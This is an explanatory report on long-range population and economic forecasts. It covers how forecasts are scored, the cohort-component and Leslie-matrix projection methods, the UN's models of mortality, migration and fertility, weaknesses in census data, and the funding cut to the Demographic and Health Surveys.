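# Fifty-year forecasts of population and great-power politics: how they are built, how they have fared, and what AI changes

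## What a fifty-year forecast claims and how it can be scored

Long-range forecasts of population and power estimate, decades ahead, how many people will live in each country and which states will have the largest economies and the most military strength. The United Nations has published population estimates and projections since 1951, and its 2024 revision is the twenty-eighth. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, publishes long-run economic scenarios every two or three years, and investment banks have produced their own since the early 2000s. Pension planners and climate modellers use these numbers. People who study international politics use them too, because a state's workforce and output limit the armed forces it can maintain.

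A fifty-year forecast made today might say how many people there will be in the mid-2070s and which country will have the largest economy. The UN expects the world's population to still be growing slowly then, towards a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). The economists Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think birth rates have already fallen too far for that. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that they expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, so the population would have been falling for about two decades by the mid-2070s.

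Economic forecasts differ just as much, and China, India and the United States each come first in at least one of them. Goldman Sachs puts China first in 2075 at $57 trillion, with India at $52.5 trillion and the United States at $51.5 trillion, according to the South China Morning Post's *Move over America, China and India will have bigger economies by 2075*. Guillemette (2025), in *OECD global long-run economic scenarios*, projects that India will pass China in the mid-2060s. Capital Economics, a consultancy, expects a slowdown to keep China from ever overtaking the United States.

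Some of this is real disagreement about the future. But the numbers are also different kinds of claim, and they measure different things.

### Projection, forecast and scenario

A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold. A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, which can be scored later. A scenario is one internally consistent possible future, usually with no probability attached.

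Projections and forecasts are judged differently once the outcome is known. Suppose a demographer calculates that a country of 50 million people will have 40 million in 2075 if women go on having 1.3 children each. Fertility then drops to 0.9 and the country ends up with 33 million. The calculation is still correct as a projection, because the demographer never claimed that fertility would stay at 1.3, but as a forecast it was 21 per cent too high.

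A conditional projection can change greatly when its assumptions change. Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, ran one model of the world economy on the UN's 2017 and 2024 revisions of its population figures, with the same assumptions about productivity growth. With the older figures, China's economy in 2075 comes to $119 trillion and the American one to $65 trillion. With the newer figures, the totals are $86 trillion and $73 trillion, so China's lead shrinks from 83 per cent to 17 per cent. The two results don't contradict each other, because each is conditional on its population figures. To forecast how the two economies will compare in 2075, a reader has to decide which population path to believe.

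The UN medium scenario, the central path in the UN's figures and the most used population projection in the world, falls between a projection and a forecast. The UN publishes it as a projection, but the Austrian newspaper Kurier labelled it "UNO-Prognose" (UN forecast) in *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), and Benzell and colleagues, who work with the data professionally, also call it a forecast. The forecast label is partly justified because the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80 per cent probability that world population will peak within this century, up from around 30 per cent a decade earlier. That is an unconditional claim about the world, so the UN has little reason to object when others score its central path as a forecast.

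Economists disclaim more firmly, but readers give their disclaimers about as much attention. Guillemette warns that long-run scenarios should not be treated as predictions. Business Today (2026) repeats the warning and then quotes the economist Hofman as saying "it seems safe to say India will be the largest economy" by the end of the century. Goldman Sachs's economists, writing on the policy site VoxEU, view their 2075 figures "less as a forecast" than as a way to uncover broad trends, but Goldman Sachs says on its own website that China "is forecast to overtake the U.S." around 2035. The disclaimer protects the producer from being scored, but most people who want a figure for 2075 want it as a prediction.

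The range of a set of scenarios depends on which futures the modellers chose to work through, so it doesn't show how likely the true figure is to fall inside it. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from IIASA, an international research institute near Vienna, includes work by the demographer Samir KC that projects population under four scenarios from a framework climate researchers use. The largest of the four populations in 2100 is 1.6 times the smallest.

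### Counting children and measuring economies

Most of the dispute about population is about the total fertility rate (TFR), the number of children a woman would have if one year's birth rates at each age applied throughout her life. Statisticians compute it by dividing that year's births to women of each age from 15 to 49 by the number of women of that age, then adding up the thirty-five results. By IMF figures, the world's TFR was 5 in 1950 and is now 2.24.

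Because women have children over many years, demographers also use cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in a given year have over their lifetimes. This is what people usually mean by family size. But the final figure for women born in 2000 won't be known until around 2050.

The two measures differ when women change the timing of births. If every woman in every generation has exactly two children, but the average age at birth rises by a tenth of a year each year, then over ten years women delay one year's worth of births past the end of the decade. Ten calendar years then contain only nine years' worth of births, so the yearly TFR is 1.8 even though every woman still has two children. When the postponement stops, the TFR returns to 2.0. Demographers call this a tempo effect. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect today's very low rates to rebound slightly in this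 way, but not to rise much further without a large change in society.

They also argue that cohort fertility can easily fall a long way, because children come in whole numbers and "it takes very little" to move a generation from 1.8 children per woman to 1.3. That drop happens if fifty of every hundred women have one child fewer than they would have had. Whether that is "very little" depends on how close those women were to stopping anyway.

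Replacement level is the TFR at which each generation just replaces itself. It is a bit above two because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so a woman needs on average 2.05 children to have one daughter, and because some daughters die before they reach childbearing age. If 98 per cent survive, the threshold is 2.05 ÷ 0.98, or about 2.1, the usual figure for rich countries. If 93 per cent survive, it is 2.2, which according to Aris is roughly Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick's figure for the whole world. The choice of threshold matters now because a world rate of 2.24 is well above 2.1 but barely above 2.2, and recent births may already have lowered that rate.

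Economic size is similarly ambiguous. Gross domestic product (GDP) at market prices converts each country's output into dollars at the exchange rate. GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for differences in price levels. If a haircut costs $30 in Chicago and 40 yuan in Chengdu, the exchange rate makes the Chinese haircut worth about $6, while at PPP the two haircuts count about the same. GDP at market prices better measures what a country can buy abroad, and GDP at PPP better measures the volume of what it produces.

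Whether China or the United States has the larger economy depends on the choice between market exchange rates and PPP. At market rates, the IMF projects a 2026 economy of $31.8 trillion for the United States and $20.6 trillion for China, about a third smaller, according to Farming Portal's *The World's Largest Economies in 2026*. At PPP, the World Inequality Lab, a research group in Paris, puts China's economy about a third larger, as Outlook Business reports. The sources above therefore give at least three answers to when China overtakes the United States: 2016 in Guillemette's PPP figures, around 2035 in Goldman Sachs's dollar figures, and never for Capital Economics. The first two are compatible because they use different measures.

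### How to score a forecast

The simplest measure of a forecast's accuracy is percentage error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, divided by the outcome. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, includes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the error was 4 per cent. That figure makes the forecast look better than it was, because most of those people were already alive in 1975 and the difficult part was forecasting growth. The forecast growth was 2.25 billion and the actual growth was about 2 billion, an error of about 12.5 per cent.

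Forecast errors can be averaged with or without their signs. If one forecast is 4 per cent too high and another is 4 per cent too low, the average error is zero with signs and 4 per cent without them. If both are 4 per cent too high, both averages are 4 per cent. Errors that fall mostly in one direction are called bias, and they usually mean that the forecasters shared a wrong assumption. A forecaster who knows about a bias can correct for it.

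Careful forecasters also give a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Out of a hundred 80 per cent intervals, about eighty should contain the outcome. If only fifty do, the forecaster was overconfident. Forecasters can easily pass this test, called coverage, by giving very wide ranges, so the width of the intervals counts too.

For yes-or-no events the equivalent is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur: of all the things a forecaster called 80 per cent likely, about 80 per cent should happen. The Brier score puts a number on each single forecast. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for "happened" and 0 for "did not", so lower is better. Applied to the UN's 80 per cent probability of a population peak in this century, it works like this:

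- If the peak comes: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it does not: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. The UN's earlier figure of about 30 per cent would score 0.49 if the peak comes. Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they believe, rather than a more or less confident one. For example, a forecaster who believes 80 per cent expects a score of 0.16 by saying so (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64), and 0.20 by claiming to be certain.

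These numbers mean little until they are compared with the score of a naive rule. Open Philanthropy gives the example of someone who assigns heads a 50 per cent chance on every coin toss, and so is perfectly calibrated without having any insight. For the 1980 population forecast, a naive forecast of no change in the number of people would have missed by 2 billion, so beating it was no achievement. A forecast that held the growth rate constant, then around 2 per cent a year, would have given about 6.7 billion and missed by 0.6 billion. The forecaster missed by 0.25 billion and had therefore learned something the trend did not contain, presumably that growth would slow. In politics the naive rule is harder to beat. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether a state's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, a random guesser had one chance in three of being right, but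 someone who always answered "the same" would have done far better.

### Why long forecasts are hard to test

Applying these scoring methods to a century of old predictions may not show how well people can forecast fifty years ahead. Open Philanthropy tried something similar with forecasts of ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much of value.

Vague wording was the first obstacle to scoring old forecasts. In 1964 forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, a description that might or might not cover a chess computer. Even an exactly worded forecast can be hard to score if nobody has recorded the outcome in the right form. A 1967 forecast put the United States population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted from age 15. Hardly any of the old forecasters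 had said how confident they were, which rules out Brier scores and calibration checks.

Selective memory can also distort judgments of long-range forecasting. Most of the arguments the reviewer had come across were anecdotal, with believers listing prescient forecasts and skeptics listing embarrassing ones. Collecting forecasts by a fixed rule before checking how they turned out avoids this problem. Open Philanthropy funded a study of this kind, with a preregistered plan and a target of at least 400 checkable forecasts. Its results were still hard to interpret, partly because the reviewer found no convincing naive rule to compare them with.

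Tetlock's project largely avoids these faults, but scoring it is slow. He asked experts questions with horizons of up to 25 years, and when he published in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. By his account, the last come due in 2026.

Fifty-year forecasts face a further problem that better record-keeping cannot fix, which is that there are few fifty-year periods to test them against. The seventy-five years since the UN's first projections contain one complete period and half of another. Data from over two hundred countries help less than the number suggests, because their populations tend to change in similar ways. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick separated the fertility of 236 countries since 1950 into a common component and a trend for each country, and 219 of the country trends point downwards. A forecaster who failed to foresee the fall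 would have been wrong in some two hundred places for what may be a single reason. Great-power rankings provide even less evidence, because each period yields only one ranking.

The remaining argument rests on how population and great-power politics behave, and it strongly suggests that population is easier to forecast. Everyone who will be over fifty at the end of 2076 is alive today. About 130 million babies are born each year in a world of more than 8 billion people, so if births next year were 10 per cent below forecast, the world total would be off by less than 0.2 per cent. Population also changes slowly because of momentum, the growth or decline that continues because of the present age structure. Economics Observatory expects momentum to drive most of the remaining growth, as the large generations born under higher birth rates reach childbearing age.

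Population changes slowly, but small differences add up over decades. The same 10 per cent shortfall kept up for fifty years means 650 million fewer people, before counting the children they would have had. In KC's scenarios, the gap grows from 1.6-fold in 2100 to 16-fold in 2300, when the projected populations range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion.

Alliances and governments can change faster than populations. Iran was an American ally at the start of 1979 and was holding American diplomats hostage by the end of it. Open Philanthropy notes that party control in established democracies is very difficult to predict even one or two elections ahead, and a fifty-year forecast of world politics spans a dozen elections in each of them. Economic size is harder to forecast than population but easier than politics. The workforce changes slowly, as population does, but productivity can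 change faster, and exchange rates can alter a ranking in a few years. Goldman Sachs's economists acknowledge on VoxEU that a sharp rise in the dollar helped make the American economy much larger than they had projected only a decade before.

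## How a population is carried forward: the cohort-component method

Most of the people who will be alive next year are alive today and one year younger, and demographers build population projections on that fact. In the cohort-component method, they carry each age group, or cohort, forward year by year using the three components of population change: deaths, births and migration. It is the most common method among demographers, and the United Nations has used it for its country projections since the 1963 revision.

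The total follows a simple accounting rule:

population next year = population this year + births − deaths + net migration

Net migration is immigrants minus emigrants. The rule always holds, but applying it to the total population doesn't help a forecaster much, because births and deaths depend on how old people are. A country of mostly twenty-year-olds will have more births and fewer deaths than a country of mostly seventy-year-olds, even if women in both have the same number of children over their lives. So demographers apply the rule to each age separately.

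### One year of the calculation

For each of 237 countries and areas, the UN starts with the number of males and females at every single age on 1 January and works through these steps:

1. Multiply the number of people of each age and sex by the share who survive the year. The survivors become a year older, so this year's 40-year-olds become next year's 41-year-olds.
2. Multiply the number of women at each age from 10 to 54 by the fertility rate for that age, and add up the births.
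3. Split the births into boys and girls and multiply by the share of babies who live to the end of the year. These babies form the new group aged 0.
4. Add the net number of migrants of each age and sex, which is negative where more people leave than arrive.

The result is the population on the next 1 January, and the UN repeats the steps until it reaches 2101. It adds migrants on 31 December, so the calculation includes no births or deaths among them in their new country during the year they move.

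Births are calculated by multiplying the number of women in each age group by that group's birth rate. Do the Math's *Peak Population Projections*, a physicist's account of building such a model at home, uses American figures for 2017. The 10.99 million women aged 30 to 34 had 100.3 births per thousand, or 1.10 million babies, and the seven five-year age groups from 15 to 49 had 3.89 million babies in total. Survival rates come from comparing the size of the same group at two dates. The world had 166.6 million men aged 55 to 59 in 2015 and 155.0 million aged 60 to 64 in 2020, so 93 per cent of them had survived five years, or about 98.6 per cent a year.

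Hardly anyone disputes this arithmetic. The Do the Math model divides the world into six regions instead of 237 countries, yet with the UN's assumptions about fertility and survival it gave a peak of 10.38 billion people in 2084, close to the UN's figure at the time of 10.43 billion in 2086. The United Nations notes that the method can't project a population by itself, because it needs future rates of birth, death and migration as inputs. Forecasters who disagree about 2076 almost always disagree about those rates.

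### The same step as a matrix

Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, write the whole step as one multiplication. For simplicity they count women only. The number of women in each age group goes into a column of numbers, n. The rates go into a square table, P, called a Leslie matrix after P. H. Leslie, who published this formulation in 1945. The top row of the table holds the number of surviving daughters per woman in each age group. The entries just below the main diagonal hold the share of each group that survives into the next one. If m is net migration by age group, then

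n(t+1) = P(t) × n(t) + m(t)

and to project another period the demographer multiplies again.

A small invented country shows what the multiplication does. It has three age groups of women, and each step lasts 30 years. At the start, 100 million women and girls are aged 0–29, 80 million are aged 30–59 and 40 million are aged 60–89. Over the next thirty years each woman in the youngest group has 0.75 daughters, which means about 1.5 children, and older women have none. Of the youngest group, 98 per cent live to join the middle group, and 90 per cent of the middle group live to join the oldest. Nobody lives to 90 and nobody migrates. The first step is

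```
| 0.75   0      0 |     | 100 |     | 75 |
| 0.98   0      0 |  ×  |  80 |  =  | 98 |
| 0      0.90   0 |     |  40 |     | 72 |
```

The new youngest group is 0.75 × 100 = 75 million, the middle group is 0.98 × 100 = 98 million, and the oldest is 0.90 × 80 = 72 million. Repeating the multiplication with the same rates gives these figures, in millions:

| Year | Aged 0–29 | Aged 30–59 | Aged 60–89 | Total |
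|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 220 |
| 30 | 75 | 98 | 72 | 245 |
| 60 | 56.3 | 73.5 | 88.2 | 218 |
| 90 | 42.2 | 55.1 | 66.2 | 163.5 |

Fertility is well below replacement throughout, so each new generation is a quarter smaller than the one before. Yet the country gains 25 million women in the first thirty years, all of them at older ages, because the 40 million women who were over 60 at the start die and 72 million take their place. By year 60 everyone alive either belonged to the youngest group at the start or descends from it. From then on the total falls by 25 per cent every thirty years, or just under 1 per cent a year, for as long as the rates stay the same.

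### Momentum in both directions

The early growth in this example is population momentum. To measure momentum by itself, the United Nations runs a scenario in which fertility moves to replacement level immediately, death rates stay as they are and nobody migrates. In the invented country, that means changing 0.75 to 1. The total then rises from 220 million to 270 million, then to 286 million, and stays there, so the age structure alone adds 30 per cent.

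Momentum can also shrink a population. Suppose the country keeps its low fertility for sixty years and only then returns to replacement level. Its population still falls by about a quarter over the next sixty years, from 218 million to 161 million, before the recovery has its full effect. This happens because 88 million women are in the oldest group and only 56 million are in the youngest.

Momentum is still increasing the world's population. According to Baselight's *Population by age group*, a copy of the UN's key messages from 2024, today's age structure accounts for 79 per cent of the projected increase to 2054, or about 1.4 billion people. The UN expects the number of women aged 15 to 49 to rise from nearly 2 billion in 2024 to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s.

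### How long people will live

The UN projects fertility with a separate model. For deaths, it starts by projecting life expectancy at birth, the average number of years a newborn would live if that year's death rates applied throughout her life.

In United Nations projections, the gain in life expectancy depends on the level a country has already reached. Gains are slow at first, when life expectancy is very low and better hygiene and nutrition are beginning to spread. They speed up when immunisation, clean water and basic medical care save many infants and children. Later, when most deaths come from diseases of old age, gains slow down again, because saving a 75-year-old adds far fewer years to the average than saving a baby.

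The curve for this is the sum of two S-shaped functions, and Raftery and colleagues give its full form. Simplified, it is

gain = k × A + (z − k) × B

A and B both rise from 0 to 1 as life expectancy rises, A at low life expectancies and B at high ones. At very low life expectancies both are near 0, and so is the gain. In the middle, A has reached 1 while B is still near 0, so the gain is k, the fastest pace. At the top, both are 1 and the gain is z, the long-run pace. Four more numbers for each country set the life expectancy at which each rise begins and the range it covers.

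No country has yet reached the highest life expectancies in the projections, so the UN bases z, the long-run yearly gain in life expectancy, on the rise in the maximum age at death. Since about 1970, the highest recorded age at death among women in countries such as Sweden and Norway has risen by about 1.25 years per decade. The average lifespan can't rise faster than the maximum forever, so the UN sets the long-run gain at about an eighth of a year per year, or roughly six years over half a century.

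For each country, the UN fits the curve to the country's own history since 1950. Where that history gives little guidance, the results rely more on other countries' histories. The UN then adds random variation, draws 10,000 possible paths and uses their mean. It calculates men's life expectancy by subtracting a projected gap from women's. The gap tends to widen until women's life expectancy reaches about 75, then narrow.

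In the 2024 revision, analysts judged the curve's results too high for 56 countries and areas and too low for 24, including Japan and the Netherlands, and changed its limits in each case. They also left the pandemic years out of the fitting and assumed that every country was back on its earlier path in 2024.

Life expectancy is a single number, but the calculation needs a death rate for every age. Ševčíková, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections*, describe the conversion that the UN adapts for countries with good records, the Lee–Carter model:

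log of the death rate at age x = a(x) + b(x) × M

Here a(x) is the usual pattern of death rates by age, M is an index of overall mortality, and b(x) is how strongly the death rate at age x responds to M. The statistician lowers M until the death rates give the projected life expectancy. At high life expectancies the UN also shifts the improvement in death rates from younger to older ages, because very few young people still die.

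The effect of falling death rates on a population depends on the ages at which they fall. A girl who survives infancy will probably work and may have children. A woman who dies at 90 instead of 85 is counted in the population for five more years but doesn't add to the workforce. In rich countries, nearly all the remaining gains in life expectancy are at older ages, so they make the population larger and older but don't enlarge the next generation.

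The effect on the world total is still large. When Do the Math kept the UN's fertility rates but froze survival at 2023 levels, the population peak dropped from 10.38 billion in 2084 to 9.56 billion in 2065. When survival instead went backwards, so that 2033 looked like 2013 and 2043 like 2003, the peak was 9.04 billion in 2048. Do the Math presents this reversal as a possibility, not a forecast, and the world has had no sustained fall in life expectancy of that kind since 1950.

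### Who will move

Migration is the hardest component to project. The United Nations warns that any long-range assumption about it is "virtually guaranteed to prove incorrect". Wars and economic crises can change the number of migrants within months, and some countries that people used to leave now attract migrants.

Even past migration is poorly known. Few countries record both arrivals and departures, so the UN works with net migration only. A country with 500,000 immigrants and 500,000 emigrants has net migration of zero, the same as a country that nobody enters or leaves. *Insights from the World Population Prospects* (Gerland 2025), a presentation by a UN demographer, lists 67 of 237 countries and areas as having official annual estimates or recorded flows.

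Elsewhere the UN often estimates migration as a residual, the growth that births and deaths don't explain. Suppose a country has 10 million people at one census and 10.9 million at the next, ten years later. If there were 1.5 million births and 0.9 million deaths in between, they explain 0.6 million of the growth, and the other 0.3 million must be net migration. Every mistake in the other figures ends up in this residual. If the second census missed 2 per cent of the population, it would show 10.68 million people, and the estimate of migration would drop from 300,000 to about 80,000. The UN corrects for undercounts before it subtracts, but the corrections are estimates too.

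In the 2024 revision the UN for the first time used a statistical model to project migration for every country. Each country's migration rate moves from its latest value towards its long-run average, with random shocks, and the UN draws 2,000 such paths. It then adjusts the countries' figures so that net migration worldwide is zero in every year. Analysts also used judgement, choosing long-run rates by hand for 32 countries and areas. For Ukraine, Poland and Germany, among others, they assumed that two thirds of recent refugees would go home and that migration would return to normal by 2026.

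Errors in migration forecasts matter most for rich countries, which have low birth rates and attract migrants, many of them at an age to work and have children. Migration can therefore decide whether a rich country's population grows or shrinks. After thirty years the invented country has 245 million women, and over the next thirty its youngest group will shrink from 75 million to 56 million. Preventing that would take about 19 million immigrant girls and young women, or some 600,000 a year, which is only 2.6 a year for every thousand women in the country. The same inflow would make little difference to a poor country growing by 2.5 per cent a year, which adds 25 people per thousand without any immigration. In the Do the Math model, which counts migration as part of survival, the survival rate at younger ages in Northern America is above 100 per cent because more people arrive than die.

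Migration cancels out in the world total, but it doesn't cancel out in a comparison between two great powers.

### Errors in the starting data

Every projection starts from an estimate of who is alive now, and for some countries the last full count is very old. When the United Nations prepared its 2024 revision, 23 countries had no census later than 2008. Lebanon's last census was in 1932, Afghanistan's in 1979, the Democratic Republic of the Congo's in 1984, Somalia's in 1987, Nigeria's in 2006 and Ethiopia's in 2007. Only 114 of the 237 countries and areas, with 54 per cent of the world's people, had a count from 2019 or later.

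The UN starts its calculation for every country in 1950 rather than at the last census. It carries the population forward using its estimates of births, deaths and migration, and compares the result with each census. If they don't match, analysts revise the rates, the census figures or the starting population and run the calculation again. The procedure works well when there are several censuses to check against, and according to Gerland 77 per cent of countries have held at least four since 1950. Lebanon has held none in that period.

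Recent censuses contain errors too. Census-takers miss people, especially young children, and many people round their age to a number ending in 0 or 5. A follow-up survey can show how many people the census missed, but the UN had such surveys for only 320 of the 1,910 censuses it used. For most of the others, it predicted the undercount from schooling, income and child mortality.

Errors in the number of children distort a projection for the longest time. Suppose the census in the invented country finds 95 million women and girls aged 0–29 when there are really 100 million. The total population is then 2.3 per cent too low at the start, 3.5 per cent too low after thirty years and 5 per cent too low after sixty, when everyone alive either belongs to the undercounted group or descends from it. If the census had missed the same number of people over 60, the error would have disappeared within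 thirty years.

Since 2022, the UN's published prediction intervals have allowed for uncertainty about past fertility, but not about the starting population or past death and migration rates. For a country that last held a census in 1984, the interval must be too narrow, probably by a good deal.

Death records are even less complete than population counts. In 117 of the 237 countries and areas, records of deaths by age are too sparse or too poor to give a full yearly series. For these, the UN uses model life tables, which are standard patterns of death rates by age, and picks the pattern that fits the data it has. For nine countries, the only such data are death rates of children under five. Records for recent years are less complete still. By March 2024, only five countries, with 1 per cent of the world's deaths, had supplied nearly complete records by age and sex for 2023. Much of this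 gap is due to delay, since 106 countries had supplied such records for 2020, but those countries accounted for only 35 per cent of deaths.

### The survey programme that lost its funding

Where governments don't register most births and deaths, demographers have to ask people about them. For forty years the main source in poor countries was the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), in which interviewers ask women about every child they have had. The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) paid for the programme, and the company ICF ran it. In *Written evidence* to a British parliamentary committee, Abdel Ghany (2026) counts more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries since 1984.

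In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled ICF's contract, worth about $237 million and due to run until 2029. Abdel Ghany dates the cancellation to January, while The DHS Program says USAID support ended in February. The cancellation affected about 60 planned surveys, including surveys already under way in 25 countries. For several months researchers could not request data for new projects, and some shared copies without permission because they feared the archive would disappear.

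The UN relies on these surveys heavily, but mainly for poor countries. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), an account of a meeting of population experts, gives the programme's share of the data behind the UN's 2024 revision:

| Data | All countries | Least developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Total fertility rate | 10% | 24% |
| Deaths under age five | 16% | 57% |
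| Adult deaths | 9% | 48% |

In some countries the surveys supply 80 to 90 per cent of everything the UN has to work with.

The programme has partly recovered. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave ICF $39 million to last until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. ICF has used the money to reopen the archive and is finishing interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries, according to Abdel Ghany. Governments, the World Bank and other donors also pay for some surveys. Jerving (2026), in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*, reported 16 surveys in progress in February 2026, and PRB reported 15 in May, with six new datasets in the previous six months.

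But the programme is now much smaller. The American contract was worth about $47 million a year, and the Gates grant comes to about $13 million. ICF has stopped training local statisticians and researching survey methods, and has paused its regular revision of the questionnaire. Some countries have postponed their surveys for lack of money. A UN task force plans to propose a long-term arrangement in March 2027, fifteen months before the Gates grant runs out.

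The missing surveys will affect projections only gradually. Each survey records births over the previous fifteen years or more, so a country that misses one still has its earlier data but lacks the most recent measurements. The UN then has to extrapolate from older data, mostly in the poorest countries, where birth rates are highest and small errors in them matter most. *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026), a post by the Overpopulation Project, which campaigns for smaller populations, cites the aid cuts as one reason the next UN revision has been delayed to 2027.

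### How many of the people of 2076 are already alive

The UN's figures are detailed enough to estimate how many of the people of 2076 are already alive. Those already alive will be 50 or older by then, so subtracting everyone under 50 from the 2076 total gives the estimate.

*How many children under 5 worldwide?*, a web page that tabulates the UN's 2024 projections, gives 3,251 million people under 25 in 2050 and 2,866 million in 2100. If the number falls in a straight line, about 3,050 million people will be under 25 in 2076. Those aged 25 to 49 in 2076 will be the survivors of the roughly 3,240 million people under 25 in 2051. If 97 per cent survive those 25 years, there will be about 3,150 million of them, which brings the number of people under 50 to 6.2 billion. The UN expects a world population of about 10.25 billion in 2076, slightly below the 2084 peak, so about 4.05 billion people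 will be 50 or older.

The assumed survival rate of 97 per cent is close to the share of girls who live to childbearing age at 2023 death rates. Using 95 or 99 per cent instead changes the result by less than one percentage point.

About 40 per cent of the people the UN expects in 2076, or 4 billion, are alive today, and forecasters need only death rates to project their number. The other 60 per cent depend on future births. If Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick's lower peak of 9 billion is right, those 4 billion people will make up at least 45 per cent of the total.

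## How the United Nations projects birth rates

To project births, the UN first projects each country's total fertility rate (TFR) with a statistical model. Alkema, Raftery and colleagues described the original model in *Probabilistic Projections of the Total Fertility Rate for All Countries* (2011), and the UN has used versions of it since its 2010 revision. The software, bayesTFR, is open source, so other researchers can run the model and compare its projections with what happened.

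### Three phases of fertility

The model divides a country's fertility history into three phases. In phase I, women have many children, typically between four and eight, and the rate is steady or rising. In phase II, the rate falls, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as it nears two. In phase III, the decline is over and the rate moves up and down around a low level.

Every country has left phase I, so the UN only has to project the other two. Under its fixed rule, a country moves from phase II to phase III the first time its five-year average TFR rises twice in a row with all three averages below 2. A country whose averages go from 1.35 to 1.42 to 1.47 has entered phase III, and a later fall does not put it back into phase II.

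By this rule, the United Nations counted 39 countries and areas in phase III by 2023, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan, Germany and France. India is still in phase II. So is South Korea, even though its TFR has fallen below one, because its five-year averages have not yet risen twice in a row. The UN therefore projects India's fertility, for now, with a different equation from the one it uses for the United States and China.

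A country's classification can change. Raftery and colleagues listed Singapore among 21 countries in phase III by 2010, but it is not among the 39, presumably because revised data or different averaging periods removed one of its two rises.

### How fast fertility falls in phase II

In phase II, the fall to expect in the coming year depends on the current level:

```
next year's TFR = f − g(f) + random error

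g(f) =   d / (1 + exp(−(4.39/Δ3) × (f − Δ4 − Δ3/2)))
       − d / (1 + exp(−(4.39/Δ1) × (f − U + Δ1/2)))
```

Here f is this year's TFR, and 4.39 is twice the natural logarithm of 9. Each of the two terms is an S-shaped curve like those in the life expectancy model, rising from 0 to d as f rises. One rises at low fertility and the other at high fertility, so the difference between them is a hump, close to zero at both ends and close to d in the middle. Statisticians call it a double-logistic function. Five numbers set its shape for each country:

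- d is the fastest yearly fall, which the model keeps between 0.05 and 0.5 children.
- Δ1 is how far fertility drops while the decline speeds up from a tenth to nine tenths of d.
- Δ2 is how far it drops at close to full speed.
- Δ3 is how far it drops while the decline slows from nine tenths of d back to a tenth.
- Δ4 is the level at which the decline has slowed to a tenth of d. The model keeps it between 1 and 2.5 children.

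The four Δs add up to U, the TFR at which the decline begins. Suppose a country has d = 0.10, Δ1 = 1.5, Δ2 = 1.5, Δ3 = 2.5 and Δ4 = 1.5. Its decline starts at seven children, and the expected falls are:

| Current TFR | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the next year | 0.010 | 0.067 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.061 | 0.021 | 0.010 |

At these speeds, the country takes a little over 60 years to go from six children to two.

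The curve never goes below zero, so in phase II fertility can rise only through the random error. The lasting recoveries in the UN's projections come from phase III.

Liu, Ševčíková and Raftery (2022), in *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate*, found that the model's random errors persist from year to year. In some large countries the correlation between one year's error and the next was about 0.7, so a country whose fertility fell faster than the curve in one year usually did so again in the next. They added this persistence to the model. Without it, the annual version projected a faster fertility decline for Nigeria than the five-year version the UN previously used.

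The historical figures for many countries are smoothed estimates, and when Liu and colleagues fitted the model to them, the typical yearly error came out below 0.02 children. Yearly changes in stable rich countries with good records are about twice that size, so the team judged that the parameter governing the errors should be at least 0.04. This minimum widened the intervals for Nigeria.

### Learning from other countries

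The UN has to estimate the five numbers for every country, but most countries don't have enough data. Raftery and colleagues counted at most 12 five-year periods for each country. Fitting five numbers to so few points gives unstable results, and a country whose birth rate has only just begun to decline has almost no data that help predict how the decline will end.

The United Nations projects birth rates with a Bayesian hierarchical model. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst starts with a probability distribution, called the prior, for an unknown number and revises it using data. In this hierarchical model, the prior for each country is the distribution of values across all countries, which the model estimates at the same time as each country's own values.

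As a simplified example, suppose the fastest yearly fall in fertility averages 0.10 children per woman across countries, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A country near the start of its decline has a short record, which gives an estimate of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.06. The best estimate weights each figure by the inverse of its variance. The world average therefore gets a weight of 80 per cent, and the estimate for the country is 0.088. If a long record gave the same 0.04 with a standard error of 0.01, the world average would get a weight of only 10 per cent, and the estimate would be 0.046.

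Burkina Faso's total fertility rate (TFR) had fallen only from about 7 in the 1980s to 6.1 in 2005–2010. Alkema, Gerland and colleagues explain in *The United Nations Probabilistic Population Projections* that the model's expected fall was about 0.4 children every five years until the TFR reached about 4, and smaller after that. The TFR would reach 2.1 at the end of the century, with an 80 per cent interval from 1.5 to 3.0. Most of the information about the later part of the decline came from other countries.

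The method works well if countries where birth rates began to fall late follow the same course as countries where they began to fall early. The United Nations says its projections implicitly assume that the conditions behind past declines will persist. It names girls' education and contraception as the main factors that could speed up the decline, and expects its medium projection to be too low if contraceptive use spreads more slowly.

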